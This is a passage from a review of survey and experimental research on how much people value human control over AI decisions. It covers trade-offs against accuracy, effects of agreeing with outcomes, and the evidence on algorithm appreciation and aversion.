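Accuracy had a larger effect than human involvement in the permit experiment, and returns had a larger effect than the final say in the investment experiments. But the size of an effect depends on how far the researchers varied the feature, so these results don't show that people place little value on control. Schaap and Bosse compared the final say with an 18-point difference in returns, which is very large when world stock markets return about 10% on average. If the effect of returns is linear, the 0.5 points that participants gave to the final say over the algorithm were worth almost 4 percentage points of return (0.5 ÷ 2.4 × 18). The same calculation for the human expert gives nearly 6. An investor who gives up 4 points of return out of 10 to keep the final say values it highly. If the experiment had compared returns of 9% and 11%,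 control might well have looked like the more important feature.

The way a study describes accuracy may also affect how much weight people give it. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) cites a medical study by Ploug and colleagues in which human involvement and explanations mattered more to people than accuracy. That study described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better" than a doctor, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons suspects that these vague terms made accuracy seem less important than a percentage would have.

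Stakes probably matter too. The job seekers, who gave human involvement more weight, had more to lose than a parking permit or £1. But none of these experiments gave the same people the same choice at both low and high stakes.

Another difficulty is that respondents had to take the performance figures as true. In real life, visa applicants have no guarantee that an algorithm is right 99% of the time. An agency learns how accurate its algorithm is partly because officials check decisions and applicants appeal against them. Human control partly serves to protect people from bad results, so someone who would insist on review of an untested system can reasonably care less about it once a researcher's guarantee has removed much of that risk.

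Many respondents don't seem to have fully accepted the guarantee. Bansak and Paulson asked them whether humans or algorithms perform better in the real world. In the bail task, about 40% thought humans were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. Another third thought algorithms were better on both counts, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. The records on the screen gave neither group a reason to favour one side. Perhaps they trusted their own beliefs over the records, or perhaps people who like human judges for other reasons also credit them with better results.

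Control can't be only insurance against mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. Any change was smaller than 3 points of support. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. Some job seekers may have doubted that an appeal would help in a system so prone to error, which would have offset the greater need for one. Or they may have wanted a hearing as a matter of respect, however good the system was. In either case, an employer or agency that improved its accuracy and then abolished appeals could not count on the improvement to make up for the loss.

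None of these experiments varied whether the decisions suited the respondent's politics, and people may trade control for agreeable outcomes on quite different terms.

### People who refuse any trade

In the choice model, every feature has a finite weight, so enough accuracy can always make up for a missing reviewer. Some people may not accept that trade. In the invented example of 100 people choosing between welfare systems, 40 always insisted on a reviewer, while the other 60 decided by the wait and would rather skip the reviewer. A researcher could still divide the average effect of a reviewer by that of a shorter wait, but the resulting exchange rate would describe nobody, because the 40 would not give up the reviewer for any cut in the wait and the 60 would not wait any longer to have one.

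The 4-point effect of human involvement in the visa experiment could come from a mild liking for it in nearly everyone. It could also come from eight people in 100 who would never pick a system without it if they had an alternative, while the other 92 don't care. A modest gain in accuracy could win support for automation in the first case, but in the second a government would still face a small group of permanent opponents, who might well be the ones who write to their representatives or go to court. Such people are even harder to detect in this experiment because respondents must choose one of the two systems even if they reject both.

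Two registrations describe planned experiments on parts of this problem but contain no results. Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned to show about 2,200 UK adults pairs of prediction tools that help social workers decide which reports about children to investigate. Without a tool, social workers miss 10 children at risk in every 100 reports and wrongly investigate 10 safe ones. The tools prevent between none and all of these mistakes. They also differ in how open they are to the public, how well they explain each prediction, and whether they only make a recommendation or make a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it. The analysis would estimate how many missed children people would accept for each safeguard, and how much that number varies from person to person. At the end, participants would see the first pair again with the sides swapped, because earlier research found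 that only about 80% of people choose consistently. A social worker remains involved in every version, so the experiment can't identify people who refuse to let AI decide alone.

The other plan is designed to find such people. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment with 1,500 American adults in May 2026. They would randomly assign each participant to read about either AI judges or autonomous weapons, and the system would either be fully autonomous or have a human who authorises or can override each decision. Participants would first say whether they would accept the AI if its results were only as good as humans'. They would then see its performance, equal treatment or cost improve by 1%, 5%, 10% and so on, up to 100%. The improvement at which a person accepts the AI is their switching point, and someone who still refuses at 100%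 is a "never-switcher".

People give up nothing when they reject a hypothetical judge, so Chan and Kurtis added a task involving money. They set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the field concerned, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants can leave the donation unchanged, or give up some or all of a small bonus to raise or cut it. Chan and Kurtis then carry out the choice of one randomly selected participant.

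Because the researchers assign human oversight at random, they can compare the number of never-switchers with and without it. If the numbers are similar, these people object to AI in courts or in war even when a human can override it. If there are far fewer never-switchers when a human can override the AI, then human control is what they refuse to trade.

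## When the AI's decision matches what people already believe

A resident who wants her street closed to cars may not mind much if an AI closes it without asking anyone. Few experiments test this with AI, but political scientists have studied a similar trade by asking how much democracy voters will give up for a party or policy they like.

### What voters give up for their party

Nearly all Americans say they support democracy. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) studied what voters do when supporting democracy means giving up something else they want. In August and September 2018, they asked 1,691 American voters to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, age, profession and other traits. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting to prosecute journalists or saying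 that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

Graham and Svolik used the same kind of choice model that researchers use to put a price on human review. Each candidate gets a score:

*score = − (policy weight × squared distance between the candidate's policy and the voter's) − (democracy weight × undemocratic position) + chance*

The variable for undemocratic positions equals 1 if the candidate holds one and 0 otherwise. Party and each further policy have their own distances and weights. In this model everyone dislikes an undemocratic candidate, including his own supporters. But a voter who is close to him on policy and far from his rival loses a lot by switching, so she may stay with him even if she values democracy as much as her neighbours do.

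Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38%. In contests between the two parties, 63% of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate was undemocratic, and 55% did when their own party's candidate was undemocratic. The party therefore lost only about 13% of its usual voters. Democracy accounted for 18% of the weight in people's choices, party for 22%, economic policy for 27% and social policy for 33%. To avoid an undemocratic candidate, the typical voter would accept an economic policy that was further from her own by half the length of the scale, but she would not vote for the other party.

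Ignorance doesn't explain this, because the vast majority of the same people had recognised the positions as undemocratic when they rated them one to three weeks earlier. They also punished their own party's candidates only about half as much as the other party's for the same positions. However, Graham and Svolik deliberately chose small steps away from democracy, so the results don't show how voters would respond to a candidate who proposed a dictatorship.

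A real election gave similar results. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared postal and election-day votes in 87 precincts and estimated that the assault lowered Gianforte's share of the election-day vote by 3.6 percentage points. The drop was smaller in more Republican precincts, and he won the seat.

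### Elections, prosperity and limits on leaders

A voter may support an undemocratic candidate because she doubts he will do what he says or expects the courts to stop him. Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026), in *Elections Without Constraints?*, avoided this problem by asking people which of two invented countries they would rather live in. Over 35,000 people in 32 countries, half of them autocracies, took part in this conjoint experiment between December 2022 and May 2023.

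Free and fair elections made people 16 percentage points more likely to choose a country, and a prosperous economy made them 15 points more likely. Free speech counted for slightly less than prosperity, and limits on what leaders can do counted for much less. A country with elections and unchecked leaders could therefore be quite attractive if it was rich. (The researchers recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and in some countries the sample was more educated than the population.)

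Almost everyone wants prosperity, so it differs from a policy that pleases one side. The closest thing to such a policy in this experiment was the country's culture, which varied in equal pay for women and in ethnic diversity. Even socially conservative respondents cared more about democracy than about either of these. This is some evidence that people don't readily give up democracy for a society that suits them, but it is weak because conservatives also mildly favoured equal pay and diversity.

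Human review of an AI's decisions is more like a limit on a leader than an election, since review and limits both stop whoever is in charge from acting unchecked. If people think of the two in the same way, they may give up review for fairly little in return. But respondents hardly saw limits on leaders as part of democracy, and they were judging those limits in the abstract. Wang and colleagues' job seekers, by contrast, were thinking of their own applications when they valued human review highly.

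### Adding agreement to the model

The score for a welfare system had no term for whether a person likes what the system decides. Adding one gives:

*score = (result quality) + (d × human control) + (e × agreement) + chance*

Result quality combines speed, errors and cost, each with its own weight. Agreement is 1 if the person wanted the decision, −1 if she wanted the opposite, and 0 if she had no view.

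Suppose a city is deciding whether to close a street to cars, and two systems are equally fast, accurate and cheap. In the first, an AI decides alone and will close the street. In the second, an official reviews the AI's decision and the street will stay open. A parent and a cyclist both want it closed, and both give human control a weight of 6. Agreement has a weight of 2 for the parent and 4 for the cyclist. Leaving chance aside, their scores are:

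| Resident (invented data) | AI alone, street closes | Official reviews, street stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Cyclist | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The parent and the cyclist value human control equally, but the parent keeps the official and the cyclist gives the official up. To tip the choice, the weight on agreement only has to be more than half the weight on control, because going from the wrong decision to the right one raises agreement by two units, from −1 to 1.

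The double standard among American voters suggests that agreeing with a decision may also lower the value people place on human control. The cyclist might want an official mainly as protection against decisions he dislikes, so human control might be worth 6 to him when the street stays open but only 3 when it closes. He would then hardly notice losing it, whereas in the table he knowingly gives up something valuable.

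These two possibilities have different consequences for a government that removes human review. If agreement merely outweighs control, people who like the AI's decisions will still want a reviewer when they can have one without giving anything up. If agreement makes control seem less important, many of them won't bother to ask for one. To find out which is true, researchers would have to vary both human review and agreement in one experiment, and see whether adding a reviewer raises support less when people like the decision.

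### A biased loan manager and a biased judge

Liu and Moore (2022), in *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions*, asked whether people treat an AI as a neutral referee on divisive issues. They recruited native English speakers online, 202 for one experiment and 302 for another. Participants read about a reliable AI that had found a suspicious pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, a judge ruled against companies in pollution cases much more often than average. Liu and Moore expected the first finding to suit liberals and the second to suit conservatives.

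The eight stories varied in whether the person was a banker or a judge, whether the issue was gay rights or the environment, and whether the person favoured or discriminated against someone. Participants in the first experiment read two stories, and those in the second read one. They then used a slider from 1 to 5 to show how much they agreed that someone should investigate the person, that they trusted the AI's judgement, and that the AI was being fair.

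Most participants were willing to see an investigation, with an average of 3.9 in both experiments. Those with average politics were less willing when the finding suited conservatives, by about half a point in the first experiment and 0.4 points in the second. That gap alone doesn't prove that agreement matters, because people of any politics may think it is worse to turn gay couples away than to favour them. Better evidence is that the gap was narrower among participants further to the right. The table shows how much it narrowed, in standard deviations, for each shift to the right of roughly one standard deviation in political position. The brackets give the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the analysis.

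| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone should investigate the person | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.49) | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.51) |
| I trust the AI's judgement | 0.06 (−0.13 to 0.26) | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.38) |
| The AI is being fair | 0.08 (−0.10 to 0.27) | 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.26) |

Whether the AI's finding matched what people already believed clearly affected their willingness to act on it, but had no clear effect on how much they trusted the AI or how fair they thought it was. In the first experiment, people who liked AI in general trusted this one more and thought it fairer, but they were not clearly more willing to act on its finding.

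This split matters because trust can carry over to the next case. A woman who trusts an AI more after it flags a judge she dislikes may also accept its next finding, even an unwelcome one. If she only wants that judge investigated, she has no more reason than before to accept the next one. In that case, a pollster who asked only whether she trusts the AI would miss her support for the finding about the judge, and one who asked only about that finding would overestimate how much authority she wants the AI to have.

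The evidence for the split is weaker than it looks, though. In the second experiment, the range for the effect on trust goes up to 0.38, above the estimated effect on investigating. Agreement may well have raised trust by an amount too small to detect with 302 people.

The samples also leaned left, averaging 3.3 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Liu and Moore had predicted a stronger effect among conservatives but found it among liberals, and they warn that their samples may have included few genuine conservatives. They estimate that a participant would have to score between about 5.5 and 6 to be as willing to act on the conservative findings as on the liberal ones, but so few people scored that high that the estimate is close to guesswork. Liu and Moore also inferred participants' views on gay rights and pollution from their general politics, though many people hold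 some views that don't fit their political label.

Supporting an investigation is also a small commitment. People would check the AI's finding, so a participant could want an investigation because she doubts the AI. Every story also included an AI, and participants might have responded the same way to a human auditor who reported the same pattern. In that case, the result is about politics and has little to do with AI. Liu and Moore propose running the stories with and without an AI.

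### When agreement does raise trust

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which agreement clearly affected trust. In it, 1,000 people in the UK chatted for three to five minutes with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 about topics such as higher taxes for the rich, animal research and quotas for women in leadership. The assistant was randomly assigned to argue for or against the topic.

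People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. The correlation between people's own support and their trust in the assistant was 0.29 when it argued in favour and −0.24 when it argued against. Both correlations are modest, as people's opinions account for less than a tenth of the differences in trust.

Participants changed their minds less with the assistants they found more persuasive. They moved further towards the assistant's position when they had started out disagreeing with it. This may be partly because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. Still, liking what an AI says does not necessarily lead people to give it more influence.

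Several differences might explain why agreement raised trust here but did not clearly do so in Liu and Moore's experiments. The assistant spent minutes defending an opinion, while the AI that flagged the judge only reported a statistical pattern, and people often find arguments for their own side more convincing. Eder and colleagues also had a bigger sample, which makes small effects easier to detect.

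Agreement can also affect whether people accept a decision-maker's authority. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users posts, each with a randomly chosen moderation decision, and told them that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had made it. Whether users agreed with the decision had a bigger effect on how legitimate they thought the process was than who had made it. The measure came from research on courts, where legitimacy includes support for an institution's power to decide a matter, which is closer than trust to a willingness to cede the decision.

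According to a summary by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, participants considered the expert panel more legitimate than the algorithm, even though they thought the algorithm was the most impartial of the four. Some also said they would accept the algorithm's decisions only under conditions such as human oversight.

If people favour an AI that agrees with them, they should turn against one they suspect of bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which some respondents received a message about a chatbot's political bias before talking to it. The stronger of two versions of the message lowered trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians using AI to gather policy information by 0.24. In that role, however, the AI only advises politicians, who still make the decisions.

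### Seeing what one expects in the figures

Besides liking or disliking what an AI decides or says, people can also have beliefs about AI itself, and these affect how they interpret evidence of how well it works. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information in a way that protects existing beliefs.

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested it with a small arithmetic problem. They told 1,692 Germans that a survey had asked people how satisfied they were with the way a city handled their applications for parking permits. One version had these results:

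| Who handled the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 |

The AI did better, with 83% of its applicants satisfied (202 of 243), compared with 78% of the clerks' (348 of 446). At a glance the clerks can seem better, because more of their applicants were satisfied in total. Other participants saw the same numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better. A comparison group saw the numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which gave them no reason to prefer either answer.

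Participants were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to find the correct answer when it strongly matched their attitudes to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly clashed with them. In a second study, with 2,464 people, Hemesath and Tepe used similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and about predicting which prisoners will reoffend. Attitudes to AI affected people's answers in both, but with the prisoner tables they only made people worse at accepting an unwelcome answer, not better at finding a welcome one.

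Partisanship doesn't seem to explain this, since the effect was much the same across political ideologies. Support for stricter state regulation of AI also made little clear difference, except on predicting reoffending, where an unwelcome answer made people up to 15 points less likely to get it right.

Some of this may not be self-deception. Only 52% got the parking question right, which is barely better than chance. People who find the table confusing may guess, and it is reasonable to guess in line with what they already think. Hemesath and Tepe also point out that people may treat the figures as one more piece of evidence, from a source of unknown quality, and discount them when they conflict with everything else they have heard.

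In either case, the exchange rates between accuracy and human control become harder to interpret. Suppose an AI makes 5 fewer errors per 100 cases than officials do, but a person who dislikes AI concludes that it makes just as many. She rejects the AI, and the researcher infers that human control is worth more than 5 errors to her, when in fact she thinks she would gain nothing by giving it up. A person who loves AI may make the opposite mistake and give up control for an improvement that doesn't exist.

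### One verdict or all the later ones

Accepting a decision an AI has made is a much smaller step than giving it authority over future ones. Participants in Liu and Moore's study supported a single investigation, those in Pan and colleagues' study judged decisions on particular posts, and those in Eder and colleagues' study gave the assistant no power at all. In all three, people already knew what the AI had decided or argued, but someone who lets an AI decide next year's cases has to guess how it will decide them.

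The cyclist's choice changes when he has to guess how each system will decide. Suppose the city will use the same system for its next 100 street closures. He expects an AI deciding alone to side with him on 80 of them, and a system with an official's review to side with him on 50. His average agreement with the AI alone is 0.6 (80 wins minus 20 losses, divided by 100), which gives a score of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The reviewed system scores 0 for agreement, because wins and losses cancel out, and 6 for human control, so he now keeps the official. He would do the same even if the AI always sided with him, because it would score only 4. A pollster who had asked him only about the one street would have counted him as willing to give up human control.

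Some people might be more willing to let the AI make future decisions than this suggests, if a series of decisions they liked convinced them that it was on their side. To test that, researchers would need to show people several rounds of decisions and then ask who should make the next ones.

No published experiment seems to have varied both human review and whether the decision suits the respondent's politics. For example, Wuttke and colleagues varied whether people could contest an AI's decisions on tax, welfare and bail, but not whether respondents would like those decisions.

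The closest match is a German experiment on COVID-19 vaccine priority, reported in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2022). The 1,602 participants read that either people or an algorithm had decided to give priority to either teachers or prisoners. Participants considered the decision less legitimate when it favoured a group they did not want to put first. This effect did not differ detectably between the algorithm and the human decision-makers.

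That result fits the simpler version of the model, in which agreement matters equally whoever decides. But it is only indirect evidence, because human officials replaced the algorithm rather than reviewing its decisions, and because preferring teachers over prisoners isn't the same as loyalty to a party. A direct test would need four versions of one system, with or without human review, and with decisions the respondent likes or dislikes. Researchers would also have to ask respondents whether they want the system to decide the next hundred cases, before they know the outcomes.

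## Algorithm appreciation and whether it extends to politics

Some people might hand decisions to AI because they trust algorithms in general, whichever side the decisions favour. Psychologists have studied this trust with tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight, and their conclusions seem to conflict. They have found algorithm appreciation, where people give more weight to advice or decisions because they come from an algorithm rather than a person, but also algorithm aversion, where people prefer a human decision-maker even when the algorithm performs as well or better.

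### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced it, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because all the algorithm did was take the average. Logg and colleagues then calculated how far each person had moved:

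*weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)*

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. The weight is the fraction of the distance from their first guess to the advice that they moved. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 with a weight of 0.45 and to 149 with a weight of 0.30. Two more experiments had similar results.

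| What participants estimated | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in the US chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a potential date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, many of whom study judgement and decision-making. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that participants would prefer the human advice.

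Participants moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's advice in all three tasks, so they still trusted themselves more than any adviser. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates. An average of that many estimates is so much better than one person's guess that participants should have adopted it completely, giving it a weight of 1, but they gave it only 0.34. They gave advice from a single person a weight of 0.24, when 0.5 would have been best. They therefore underused the algorithm more than they underused the person.

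Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 US national security professionals who forecast for a living, and who largely disregarded advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received the same advice. If officials who review AI decisions are like these professionals, they may overrule the AI when it is right, though forecasting world events is rather different from checking benefit claims.

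### Losing confidence after a mistake

The best-known evidence for aversion is a few years older. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people in a university laboratory play business school admissions officers and predict how well real students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model also predicted how well each student had done, using the same details.

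Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, one made 15 predictions and saw the true results, one did both, and one did neither. Participants then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

People who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it. It made visible mistakes, though it was more accurate than they were. Among those who saw both its predictions and their own, its average error was about 23 percentile points and theirs was about 27. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not clearly lower people's confidence in themselves.

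The effect also appeared when the model was far better. In another task, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these people were clearly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

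### How both results can be true

Logg and colleagues tested people before they had any evidence of how well the algorithm worked. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes, while those who had not watched it either preferred it or were about evenly split. People may therefore start with high expectations of algorithms and lose confidence in them sharply after seeing an error.

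It also matters whose judgement the algorithm would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, without showing them any past results. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of those whose alternative was another participant's estimate and 66% of those whose alternative was their own. A summary on Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* page mentions another possible explanation, that people favour algorithms when deciding for others but not for themselves. That fits the dating task but not the airline task, in which most people trusted an algorithm with their own bonus.

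The two research teams also asked people to give up different amounts of control. Participants who received advice about a man's weight could ignore it, which is the lowest level of delegation. The admissions officers had to choose one source of predictions for all ten students and could not switch after a bad one. Their choice is closer to letting an AI decide, although they risked only a bonus of up to $10.

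Most people who tell a pollster what they think of AI judges or AI welfare officers have never seen one at work, so they are more like the people in the experiments who had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. Once a government uses such a system, its errors can become national news. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting fraud in child benefits contributed to false accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. If voters react as the admissions officers did, support for a system will fall in the few years after it is introduced, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced.

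### Decisions about people

Guessing a weight has a right answer and affects nobody else. In a study published in October 2025, researchers asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of which involved a serious risk. In every country, a strong majority preferred the human.

The researchers randomly varied what people read first. A short account of the human's expertise increased the majority for humans by 3 percentage points, and a short account of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11. People who read both were 8 points less likely to prefer the human than people who read neither, as we would expect if the two effects simply add up. So reading about the human's expertise doesn't seem to have made the algorithm's data less persuasive. An 11-point drop would still leave a majority of 70%, for example,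 at 59%.

Experience with algorithms better predicted who would accept one. The preference for humans reversed among people who had had good experiences and also read about the algorithm's data. But the researchers could not assign good experiences at random. People who already like algorithms probably use them more and remember the results more favorably, so they may have liked algorithms before they had the good experiences.

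In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found that a majority of participants chose an algorithm over a person to make a decision about fairness. They recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. A first version of the paper came out in March 2022, so the participants had not yet seen ChatGPT. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a dull counting task and a puzzle from an intelligence test, which represented luck, effort and talent respectively. Chugunova and Luhan then put them in pairs and asked who should redistribute the pair's tokens. One option was a stranger with no stake in the result, instructed only to make a fair decision. The other was an algorithm that followed the patterns in several hundred people's answers about what would be fair.

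Participants chose the algorithm 64% of the time, although there was no correct way to share the tokens. They then rated the decisions on seven-point scales for fairness and for how happy they were with them. Controlling for what was decided, human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on both scales. Getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no difference to participants' ratings.

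Rewarding effort and sharing everything equally are both recognisable ideas of fairness, but 13% of the algorithm's decisions followed no such idea, compared with 3% of the humans'. Participants rated these decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether the algorithm or a human had made them. A better algorithm would avoid this penalty, but it would still lose the quarter of a point that participants took off simply because no human had decided.

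Chugunova and Luhan tested whether people chose the algorithm because they feared a biased human. They had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings, a trivial choice that is known to make people favour those who chose the same one. In some sessions the human decision-maker could see each participant's choice. Participants rated decisions as less fair in those sessions, so they had noticed the risk of bias. But they chose the algorithm just as often whether the human might be biased in their favour, might be biased against them, or knew nothing about the paintings.

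The two options make the result less surprising. The human was one anonymous stranger, while the algorithm drew on the opinions of hundreds of people, so participants who chose the algorithm may have wanted the judgment of many people rather than one. The difference in stakes may matter too, since participants in Hamburg earned less than €9 on average, while the six-country study mostly asked about serious risks. Everyone in Hamburg had also read where the algorithm's data came from, and this information made algorithms more popular in the six-country study.

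Participants in Hamburg also gave up no control when they chose the algorithm, because they could not question or reverse the stranger's decision either. A welfare claimant who can argue with an official gives up that ability if she accepts an AI instead.

### What experience and information change

If using algorithms makes people trust them, support for AI in government should grow as more employers and banks use it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this on more than 1,500 American workers (King's College London, *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, 2026). They began the study in February 2023 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs.

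The workers first said whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a human for public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols. A few days later, either an algorithm or a named member of staff assigned them to a job they wanted, which paid $3, or to one they didn't, which paid $1. Margalit and Raviv made these assignments at random, and the work was the same in both cases. Several days later, the workers answered the questions about public decisions again in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer.

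Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on AI in government did not change, whether the algorithm had given them the good job or the bad one. This makes the six-country results weaker evidence that good experiences win people over. However, the workers dealt with the algorithm only once, with $2 at stake, and years of good or bad treatment might have more effect.

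What the workers read did change their views. Their job was to rate eight short comments by experts, and Margalit and Raviv randomly assigned them comments about either AI or fashion. Some of those assigned to AI read mostly positive comments and became more supportive of its use in government, while others read mostly negative ones and became less supportive. For example, support for using AI in decisions about where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher after positive comments, and 8 points lower after negative ones, than among workers who had read about fashion.

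Positive comments also won over some of the workers who were initially sceptical. That contrasts with the Germans who misread a table of figures when the answer clashed with their attitudes to AI. This may be because an expert's comment is easy to understand, while a confusing table makes it easier for people to see what they want.

The comments had little effect on views about parole and other decisions that punish people. According to Columbia University's profile of Raviv, these are among the uses of AI that Americans oppose most, along with judging individuals instead of groups. The comments therefore persuaded the workers mainly about the uses of AI that had worried them least.

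Thinking about AI can also change how people see the humans it might replace. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, as the University of Exeter reported in *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. Everyone answered for both AI and human recruiters, in random order. People who considered AI first were more worried about human recruiters than people who considered humans first, who were less worried about AI.

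Both effects favor AI, because the comparison makes humans look worse in one case and AI look better in the other. A pollster who asks only about discrimination by AI may therefore find more concern than one who asks about human recruiters first. Stoeckel suggests that such comparisons could make people more open to AI in some settings. But the experiment measured fear of discrimination, and in Hamburg the possibility of human bias lowered people's ratings without making them more likely to choose the algorithm. A job applicant who decides that human recruiters are biased may want stricter rules for them rather than an AI replacement.

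### Whether trust in experts or machines predicts deference

People who are comfortable leaving decisions to experts might feel the same about AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) looked for the attitudes that go with a good opinion of AI. They used answers that 40,960 people in 24 countries gave in 2024 and 2025 to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. About 57% of those who gave an opinion said that AI is good for humanity.

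The best predictor of a favourable view of AI was a belief that science and technology make the world better. People who were open to having experts make decisions were also more favourable to AI, but this pattern was weaker. The question about science adds little to the prediction, though, because people's other answers contain much of the same information. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, Flanders and Nungsari's statistical model identifies which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, it is still right 75% of the time.

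Nobody asked these people whether AI should decide anything, and Flanders and Nungsari point out that a favourable opinion of AI's place in society is different from a willingness to delegate. A nurse who expects AI to find new drugs can truthfully say that it is good for humanity and still want a human judge at her trial. The survey therefore links trust in experts to liking AI, and leaves open whether either makes people willing to be governed by it. (The view that experts should replace politicians altogether is a separate matter.)

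Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, did ask about deference. They use "algority" to mean a tendency to treat an algorithm as an authority on what is true and what to do. Between November 2022 and January 2024, they surveyed 610 people, starting with computer science students in Milan and spreading the questionnaire through personal contacts. More than 60% of respondents were under 26, so the sample does not represent Italy's population.

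Participants rated their trust in automated systems and then said how much they would rely on AI in several situations. The table shows the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Willingness to rely on AI | Correlation with trust in automation |
|---|---|
| Letting AI replace experts | 0.26 |
| Preferring AI for a criminal judgement | 0.18 |
| Preferring AI to assess creditworthiness | 0.16 |
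| Following a satnav over a friend's directions | 0.16 |

These correlations are all weak. A correlation of 0.18 means that trust in automation accounts for roughly 3% (0.18 squared) of the differences in how people ranked on preferring AI for a criminal judgement. The correlations may be weak partly because Milella and Cabitza measured each situation with a single question, and single answers are noisy. But trust in automation's correlation with following a satnav is not clearly higher than its correlation with preferring an AI judge, as it should be if trust mattered a great deal for small choices and very little for grave ones.

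People who thought it more important to respect authority were slightly less willing to have AI make a criminal judgement, with a correlation of −0.11. They may regard a human judge, but not a computer, as a proper authority. However, this was the only situation in which Milella and Cabitza found a clear relationship, and they made so many comparisons that one could easily appear by chance.

### Using a tool and being ruled by one

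A driver who follows a satnav can ignore it at the next junction, find out the same day whether it was right, and delete it if it keeps sending her into traffic. A claimant whose benefit an AI has refused cannot ignore the decision or choose another system, and she may never learn whether it was wrong about her. Other people live under the same system, so her accepting it does not settle whether they should have to.

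Most of the evidence for algorithm appreciation comes from situations like the driver's. The people who guessed a man's weight were free to ignore the algorithm's advice. They gave that advice a weight of 0.45, but this does not mean that they would have let the algorithm make 45% of their decisions, let alone anyone else's. Even the admissions officers who chose the model for all ten students were risking only their own money.

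Liking AI probably makes people more open to some political uses of it. In König's German survey, liking AI accounted for the link between wanting experts to run politics and supporting AI that helps to prepare decisions. But politicians still make the decisions when AI is used this way. Pickering and colleagues found that people in both the UK and Japan rated AI that helps politicians above AI that decides for them. In one of Liu and Moore's experiments, people who liked AI in general trusted its finding more but were not clearly more willing to act on it.

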